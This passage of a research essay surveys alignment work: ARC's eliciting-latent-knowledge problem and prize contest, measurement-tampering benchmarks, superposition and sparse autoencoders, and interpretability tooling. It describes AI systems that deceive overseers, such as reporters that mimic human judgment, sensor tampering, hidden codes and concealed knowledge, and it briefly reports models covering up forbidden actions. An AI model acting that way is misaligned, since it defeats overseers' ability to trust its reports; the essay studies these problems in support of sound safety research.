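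He agreed with critics that experiments were necessary. Even a method that looked sound on paper would need years of practical work, and he expected that work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, in which case only experiments would matter, so he wanted both kinds of research done in parallel.

The method's weak point is that it relies on judging which failure stories are plausible. Anyone can say that any proposal will fail in some situation its designers didn't consider. Christiano deals with this by adding detail until the story either contradicts something he knows or convinces him. One experienced researcher who admired the method felt unable to apply it, because it takes a fair amount of intuition. Christiano compared the method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers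 told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied this method to an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan that they would rate most highly.

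Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast what the camera will show after the theft unless its calculations represented the theft somewhere.

The obvious remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and answers with that.

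| What happens | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Can people label this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

The reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, and people can't label that case correctly because the fake would fool them. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 of them wrong in a predictable way. A human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a perfectly informed honest reporter matches only 9,980, so training favours the simulator.

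Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, but they said a failure story must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A clear case is a model that predicts the effects of a theft while denying that the theft will happen. Two people can therefore agree that a proposal has failed without agreeing on what it means for a machine to know something.

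*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, does not claim to have discovered the problem. Many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years, and the report presents its contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion. In a comment on Christiano's method, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recalled that in about 2016 people had objected to amplification by asking how a group of helpers could check a translation if each of them knew only one of the languages. Shah thought Christiano's later writing about information that overseers cannot reach was mostly a clearer and more general form of that objection.

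So others had already noticed the problem, but about five years passed before anyone stated it in this form. In the constant-rate model used earlier, a gap that long has an 8 percent chance if others arrive at a rate of 0.5 per year and a 61 percent chance if the rate is 0.1. This favours the lower rate, as does Christiano's remark that very few people were taking his kind of approach. But the field was small in 2016 and growing quickly, so the rate was probably rising by 2021.

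### A round of builder and breaker

ARC treated the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a case in which that training produces a bad reporter.

In one round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training, so training no longer favours it.

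The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as an honest reporter would. But the AI system might later exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. The observer it imitates would miss this, so the reporter would report that the diamond was safe.

The builder can then use AI assistants to improve people's understanding, for example through debate. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants would work perfectly and be honest. The breaker can still respond that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than working out an explanation that people can follow. For example, people might have the resources to build a future system that predicts how proteins fold, but not one that explains why. The bad reporter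 then imitates the best-informed person that the available resources allow, and the AI system can still fool that person.

More labels from people don't seem to solve the problem, so the builder can try penalizing reporters for how they work. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. Penalizing complexity should therefore favour the translator. The breaker replies that if the predictor is large and alien enough, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of a person. A penalty on computing time held up better, and the report left it as a direction for further research.

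None of the proposals in the report survived, but Christiano gave a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance that progress within a year would substantially change the outlook.

### What 197 proposals showed

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample described so far, and $50,000 for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat. ARC also awarded smaller sums to four people who had already made proposals.

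According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by mid-January, a few weeks after the report appeared. By the February deadline, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

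Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the organizers admitted that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. They sorted about 90 percent of the entries into sixteen families, averaging eleven entries each. If any one entrant had not taken part, someone else would usually have submitted a similar idea.

One family of proposals used continuity. In one example, a thief makes a series of attempts, each time putting a false picture in front of the camera a little faster. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames, so no viewer could notice. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The builder could therefore penalize abrupt changes in the answers. ARC replied that the predictor might represent the world as sentences, where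 inserting "not" changes the text slightly but the meaning enormously. The organizers noted that Taylor and colleagues had discussed a similar intuition in 2016.

ARC found new perspectives, tricks or counterexamples in several entries, though it didn't identify them all. At a minimum, the prizewinning proposals forced ARC to make new assumptions. Another family of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI system with some task. In simple versions, the two systems could develop a secret code based on phrasing. Better versions removed unnecessary wording and checked the answers for consistency. To defeat these versions, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

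The contest is a rare direct measure of how many people can work on a problem once somebody has stated it. Entrants didn't need much preparation. Holden Karnofsky had never written machine-learning code, but he submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had not been ineligible for a prize as a member of ARC's board. He estimated that the work took him 20 to 30 hours. MIRI had run workshops on the shutdown problem for talented mathematicians and got no really good idea from them, although none of ARC's entrants solved ARC's problem either.

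The convergence is weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be, because every entrant started from the same report, which listed strategies and why they fail. The prize money attracted people who might otherwise have done something else. The contest was also only for solutions, so it shows how easily others could replace the solvers, but not how easily someone else could have stated the problem.

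It also tested whether people could agree on what counts as a failure. Usually they could, but the organizers acknowledged many fuzzy judgement calls. One entrant protested that nobody had found a counterexample to his proposal. Christiano misunderstood it at first, and after a long exchange offered a failure story that he thought would work but had not yet formalized.

After about nine months of work on the problem, Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. Xu did not expect ARC to relax the problem until it found what looked like a fundamental reason the original was impossible. A reader called this a mistake. Training data never fully determine what a model learns, so a solution has to exploit some structure in the model, and the reader argued that no such solution can work for every possible model.

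### From the worst case to the average

Another comment on *My research methodology* lists five standards for accepting a safety method, including Christiano's worst-case one. Under a more lenient typical-case standard, researchers look hard for ways a method could fail and accept it if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Experiments usually measure how often a method succeeds on a set of examples, which is an average-case measure.

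Collin Burns and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment at the end of 2022. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, then searched a language model's internal activity for a pattern that marked one statement as true and the other as false, without using labels for which was which. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), this work established that language models represent the truth internally even when their answers are unreliable.

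In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that the method failed to generalize in very basic ways, and *MechELK* (2026) criticizes it for struggling with multi-step reasoning. ARC's 2021 objection to consistency checks also applies. A person's beliefs about a statement and its opposite would usually be consistent too, so the search might find a human simulator.

Researchers at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then built a dataset based on the vault. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) wrote templates that generate thousands of small computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the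 protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond.

The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which contain successful tampering. A detector has to tell real diamonds from fake ones without seeing the true answers for the untrusted programs. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen fake one. Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a second dataset, where the task is to tell whether a code function is correct or merely passes its tests, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques. Roger and colleagues released the code and all four datasets, and described the diamond programs as the least realistic of the four.

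A high average score can hide the danger that ARC was worried about, because the score treats the examples as a random sample, while a planner searches for the exceptions. Suppose a system can choose from many plans, including 100 that tamper with the camera and look better than any honest plan. If a detector catches each of the 100 with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is still 99.4 percent. If one does, the system will choose it over every honest plan.

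*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the open-source research group EleutherAI, takes its problem directly from ARC's report. Alex Mallen and colleagues at the group trained "quirky" models that gave systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could often still recover the right answer.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family behaved as if it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective technique was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. ARC had suspected in 2022 that a solution would have to look inside the model. The new result doesn't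 refute that, because the technique worked on three kinds of planted secret and could still fail on others. But nobody could have learned how well it works on actual models from failure stories alone. Samuel Marks, a co-author, is probably the Sam Marks who won the largest prize in the first round of ARC's contest.

These tests need an answer key, so the experimenters choose hidden facts that people can state and check. This excludes the hardest case in ARC's report, in which the predictor's concepts don't match human ones and nobody knows how to translate between them. Progress on the tests may therefore be weak evidence of progress on that case. *MechELK* reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. That is useful to someone auditing many answers, but by ARC's standard the other 21.7 percent are enough to reject the method.

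Dropping the worst-case standard also allows researchers to try ideas that ARC already rejected. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then, when the model is in use, asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Several contest entrants proposed versions of this in 2022. ARC objected that the model might learn what each kind of evaluator in the training data would say, and then behave badly when asked about a kind that never appeared there. Anyone who reads the 2022 discussion will know to test for this failure, and an experiment can show how often it happens in current models, which the objection alone could not.

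The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself kept to the worst case and went on to study a more mathematical question it considered central to the problem: how to make reasonable estimates by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

A formal definition came from elsewhere, four and a half years after the report. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent the world as a diagram of causes and effects. Some of its variables are visible to the developers and others are not. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI system considers most probable. With these definitions, they proved two results about training on an evaluator's feedback:

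- If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answer, provided the training procedure has no preference among equally capable systems.

The second result is a theorem that formalises ARC's argument that the two reporters both behave perfectly in training. Like the theorems about the shutdown button, it shows which assumption a solution has to drop. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, which removes the mismatch of concepts behind all of ARC's counterexamples. Even then, judging a system only by its behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. One of their suggestions is to base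 some of the feedback on what happens inside the system, which would require researchers to work out what its internal activity means.

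## Superposition: why single neurons carry several meanings

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore can't go through a network labelling each neuron with one recognizable thing, such as a dog's snout or a mention of Paris.

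The most influential explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a French word in a sentence. In 2022 a team at Anthropic turned this idea into a model simple enough to work through by hand. Other groups took it up within months, which never happened with the shutdown problem. By late 2026, though, researchers doubted both the idea and the main tool developed from it.

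### Cat faces, cars and neckties

In 2017 Chris Olah and two colleagues published pictures of what activates the neurons of an image-recognition network. One neuron responded to both animal faces and car bodies, and the researchers concluded that single neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. The most famous neuron with several meanings, from a network called InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

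Two years later, Olah and Nick Cammarata found a car-detecting neuron that fed into neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they thought the network was storing the car among the dog neurons so that later layers could read it back out. This would save neurons and cause little confusion if cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. They presented the circuit as an example of superposition in a 2020 article, *Zoom In*.

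Researchers working on language had already found a similar mixture. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that appear near it. "Tie" gets only one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have, which they called "linear superposition". They recovered the senses by sparse coding, which finds a set of basic directions, here about 2,000, such that each word's vector is a sum of just a few of them.

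Arora's group thought the mixture came from the language, because one spelling has several uses and the vector blends them. Olah and Cammarata thought it came from the network, which had too few neurons and so used single neurons for several meanings. Only the second explanation implies that a network's neurons are misleading in general.

Noticing polysemantic neurons took little more than looking at the images or sentences that activate a neuron most. Anyone who inspected enough neurons would have found one, so this discovery didn't depend on any particular person. It was less obvious that all the cases might share one cause, and that somebody could study that cause without a real network.

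### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of *n* numbers, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers and then rebuild the original. The rebuilt list is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each entry of the list *x* stands for one feature. It is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. W is a grid of weights with one column per feature. Multiplying *x* by W gives a shorter list, and multiplying that list by Wᵀ, the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, restores the original length. The bias, *b*, is a list of numbers added to the result, and ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero to give the output, *x′*. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ, and training minimizes the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared error weighted by importance.

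The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and room for only one number. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active (one minus the sparsity). The network can store one feature exactly and always output the average of the other, p/2. Its expected error is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4.

It can also store both features in opposite directions, by setting W = [1, −1] and using no bias. The single stored number is then x₁ − x₂, where a positive value represents the first feature and a negative value the second. If the features are 0.8 and 0, the network stores 0.8 and rebuilds both exactly. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, it stores 0.5 and rebuilds 0.5 and 0, an error of 0.3 in each. Whenever both features are active, each error equals the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. Both are active with probability p², so the total expected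 squared error is 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.

| Chance that each feature is active | Error from keeping one | Error from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two formulas are equal at p = 4/7. Sharing is better if each feature is active less often than that, and much better if features are rare. Without the ReLU, the network would rebuild 0.8 and 0 as 0.8 and −0.8, and sharing would never be better.

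Whether sharing is best also depends on the features' relative importance. At p = 0.1, sharing gives the lowest error as long as neither feature is more than 17.5 times as important as the other. At p = 0.5, that limit falls to 1.5, and beyond it, dropping the less important feature gives a lower error. The best arrangement switches abruptly from sharing to dropping at the limit. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and found it both in formulas like these and in the networks they trained.

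"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent they stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Real networks have far more room for this because they have many more dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

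Little of the mathematics was new. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that earlier interpretability papers had speculated about superposition, and that it is closely related to compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from few measurements. They say their main contribution was to show directly that superposition occurs in a neural network. They also say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

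The problem statement lacks something important, a usable definition of a feature in a real network. In the toy network, the experimenter chooses the features. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues use a working definition in which a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and nobody can use it to list the features of an actual language model. People could check a proposal against the requirements for corrigibility or the failure stories about the guarded vault, but they had no known set of features against which to check a proposal for undoing superposition in a real network.

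The toy model came about two and a half years after *Zoom In*. In the constant-rate model used earlier, a gap that long has a 29 percent chance if others arrive at a rate of 0.5 per year and a 78 percent chance at 0.1, so it is weak evidence of how soon someone else would have produced similar work. Stronger evidence comes from Adam Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research, who released *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) about three weeks after *Toy Models*. They asked how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among its features. In their toy model, the most important features tend to get a whole dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none.

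Three weeks is too short to plan, carry out and write up such a project, so the Redwood group had almost certainly started before Anthropic published. But their paper cites *Toy Models*, and both groups belonged to the same small community around San Francisco, where people hear about projects before the papers come out, so they were not working in isolation. Still, a solvable model of polysemantic neurons would probably have appeared by the end of 2022 or soon after, even without Anthropic's paper.

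### One tool from several groups

If features are overlapping directions and only a few are active at once, a researcher can try to recover them by looking for a larger set of directions, as Arora's group did for word senses. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the original network's internal activity, *a*, computes a longer list of codes, c = ReLU(Ea + b), and approximates *a* as Dc. Training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the codes, which keeps most of them at zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature.

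In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the London company Conjecture reported testing an autoencoder on artificial data. They mixed 512 known directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and the autoencoder recovered them. Its results on a small language model looked quite different, and they could not tell whether it had found the true features. An Anthropic researcher commented that a team there had been working on very similar things.

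Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, others had to rebuild the experiment. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* released an open version and mentions two more replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, reported that autoencoder features in language models were on average easier to interpret than neurons. Within weeks, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they broke down a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

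Anthropic's team described the outside work as independent of their own, but also as a response to *Toy Models*. Sharkey and colleagues likewise said they started because of Anthropic's results. So if either group had not built sparse autoencoders for language models, the other would still have built them at about the same time. The parallel work is much weaker evidence that anyone would have built them in 2023 if nobody had published the toy model.

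In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues used sparse coding on the internal activity of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and described that activity as a linear superposition of simpler factors. So both the tool and the idea existed before *Toy Models*, but few people followed them up, as happened with Mendel's work on peas. The toy model gave interpretability researchers a reason to expect hidden features and a setting where they could see a method succeed, which may have mattered more than the algebra.

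### Trying the tool on ordinary tasks

Autoencoders soon turned out to have systematic faults. One is that the penalty makes them underestimate how active their features are. Suppose a single code has to rebuild the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the code itself. The best code is then 1.5, because raising it to 2 would add 0.5 to the penalty but remove only 0.25 of squared error.

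A deeper fault is that an autoencoder with fewer codes than there are true features will merge features that tend to occur together, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. Suppose half of all dogs in a text are barking, nothing else barks, and the autoencoder has only one code, of fixed strength, for both features. If the code stands for "dog" alone, it misses the barking half the time, and the average squared error is 0.5. If it stands for "dog, plus half a bark", it is always off by half, and the average squared error is 0.25. Training reduces this error, so it produces the mixture, which the autoencoder was meant to remove. Chanin and colleagues think that both conditions, too few codes and correlated features, almost certainly hold in language models.

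A readable feature is also weaker evidence than it seems of what a network has learned. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), autoencoders find similarly interpretable features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of the structure must therefore come from the text or the method.

There was no answer key, so the natural test was whether autoencoders help with a task people already care about. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and were disguised with different tricks. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work better despite these differences than one that could use every number in the layer.

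An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on new examples. A probe based on one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also fell short, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task needed.

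Smith and colleagues pointed out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and that the ordinary probe may succeed by blending many concepts, in which case the result would not show a flaw in the autoencoder. They would not have changed direction over one result, but other groups had also had disappointing results in probing, in steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity) and in removing knowledge from models. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, clear successes should be easier to find. They gave the work lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

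*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the group behind one of those other studies, describes the same pattern repeating, with promising results that disappeared when the researchers looked harder for a strong, simple method to compare with. They had wanted autoencoders to perform better, which makes their negative result more convincing.

The case against autoencoders is incomplete. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to the negative result on steering by reporting that autoencoders can beat simple baselines. DeepMind's team also found one practical use for them. Autoencoder features quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, though the team thought simpler methods might have caught this too. Autoencoders seem most helpful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Probes need labelled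 examples of what they are meant to detect, so the harmful-request test, which provided them, favoured probes.

### Are the neurons tangled at all?

All of this work assumes that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, but there are other possible causes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that the random starting weights can make a neuron polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

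Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further and rejects the examples that made the idea popular, including his own. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The car was not hidden among dog neurons either, because nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. That was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed, and he knows of no other in print.

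Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new triggers during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. He also blames the old network's architecture. After changing the architecture but keeping the network's size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

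Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Better tools, newer models and a different standard may each explain some of the difference. Cammarata says his figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and also predicts the word "boat" could be counted as having one job or two. Researchers still have no agreed test for whether a neuron's meanings are unrelated, seven years after Olah and Cammarata found their circuit.

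The essay divided researchers. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one reader called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Within weeks, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cited the essay as a reason to study neurons directly.

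*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of one) if its prediction error may rise by at most 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not contradict Cammarata's estimate, which the inneratom group plans to test separately. Even if every neuron had a single clear job, a person would still have to follow hundreds of thousands of jobs to explain one token in the largest model.

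Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. A transformer passes information along a list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors expects something like superposition there, because many layers have to share limited space, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If this is right, *Toy Models* describes a real phenomenon, but it doesn't explain the neurons with several meanings that prompted the paper.

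These objections question whether the toy model describes the networks people care about, which *Toy Models* left open, but they don't affect its algebra. Many researchers treated the question as more settled than that, partly because of one circuit in one image network. If Cammarata is right, the most valuable discovery was that this circuit had another explanation, and nobody published it for six and a half years after *Zoom In*. In the constant-rate model, a gap that long has a 4 percent chance at a rate of 0.5 per year and a 52 percent chance at 0.1. The rate was probably low at first because watching thousands of neurons grow during training has only recently become easy. There was also little reward for rechecking an example that everyone accepted.

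### Less than full understanding

Meanwhile, the largest interpretability teams were giving up on ambitious reverse-engineering, the aim that had made superposition seem urgent. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched to problems where it could measure progress directly.

Anthropic, which produced both *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, made a similar announcement a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text has gone better.

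One such method needs no list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and another copy to rebuild the pattern from the description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description conveyed more about the pattern. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Subhash Kantamneni had earlier led one of the studies in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes. The training does not require the descriptions to be faithful. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them.

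Lindsey's main reasons come from how recent models behave and have little to do with whether superposition exists. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading it. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. A team that needs answers within eighteen months has less use for a theory that might take ten years to produce useful results, even if the theory is correct.

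## Software and open models for interpretability

Researchers who study neurons, autoencoder features or translations into text all have to get at the numbers inside a network while it runs. Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually show only its output text. People who download a complete open model can see everything in principle, but they still need software that stops the computation at the right point.

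### Getting inside a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Researchers need to read them, save them for later (known as caching) and change them. Activation patching, a common experiment, involves all three. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves every layer's activations. They then run it on the second sentence, but overwrite one layer's activations at the landmark's name with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that layer was carrying the information about which landmark was named. Repeating this for every layer and word shows where the information travels.

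PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, allows this through hooks. A hook is a small function that a programmer attaches to one part of the network, and it runs whenever the computation reaches that part. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a hook sets three neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B to 10. The model then writes the opposite of what it otherwise would, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This takes six lines of code with PyTorch's own hooks and three with NNsight, the library the paper introduces.

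So one experiment on one model didn't require a special library, but moving to a second model caused problems. Most open language models are available through a Hugging Face library, which keeps each model's own naming. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 but `model.model.layers` in Llama, so hooks written for one fail on the other. Researchers wrote new hooks for each experiment, and other groups could seldom reuse them. Models too large for one computer were even harder to study, because their activations are spread across several machines.

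### From Garcon to TransformerLens

Anthropic solved the problem for itself early. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described a tool that loads a model of any size onto a server and names the points where a researcher can read or replace activations. It needed only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems, and the company's interpretability team eventually used it for nearly everything. Elhage and colleagues explained the design and invited other laboratories to get in touch, but they did not release the code, which was closely tied to Anthropic's models and computers.

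Neel Nanda, one of the tool's authors, then left Anthropic to do independent research and wrote TransformerLens in 2022. In a note published with it, Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated" with the existing open-source software, which offered plenty for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. Nanda acknowledges that Garcon's interface heavily inspired TransformerLens's core features. A user can load a model with one line of code and save its activations with another. Nanda wanted people without a company's resources to be able to enter the field, and stressed that many open problems needed only a small model and a free online notebook.

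Everyone outside the large laboratories had the same need, but few had used a good tool every day and then lost it, so few knew exactly what they lacked.

No available count reliably measures how many people use TransformerLens. The project's own gallery lists eight pieces of research, all from 2023, and Nanda co-wrote five of them. In 2025 a supporter commenting on an appeal for donations on the funding site Manifund reported that more than 500 public code repositories depended on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and the testing organization METR. DepScope's *transformer_lens* page showed 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026. But according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, cached copies lower such counts, unofficial copies of the archive can raise or lower them, and a high count does not show that a package is good.

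There is some evidence that TransformerLens has helped newcomers. ARENA, a training course, uses the library for its interpretability exercises. Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercises, called it invaluable to the course's creation. A forum commenter suspected that the library and its worked examples had done a great deal to popularize the field. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still describes the library as a key practical tool.

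All of this evidence shows that people use the libraries, but not how much difference the libraries make. Suppose that 500 projects use a library. Without it, 400 would have used another one and lost nothing, 80 would have spent a week each writing hooks, and 20 would never have started. The library's effect is then 80 weeks of work saved and 20 additional projects. If no other library had existed, its effect would have been much larger, but the count would still be 500. The 20 projects probably matter most, but download counts can't identify them. Many would belong to beginners, who are the least able to write their own tools.

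### The other suppliers

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, released a smaller toolkit called baukit in the same year as TransformerLens. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a library built mainly at Stanford that lets users describe their changes to a model in a standard format and share the changed model with others.

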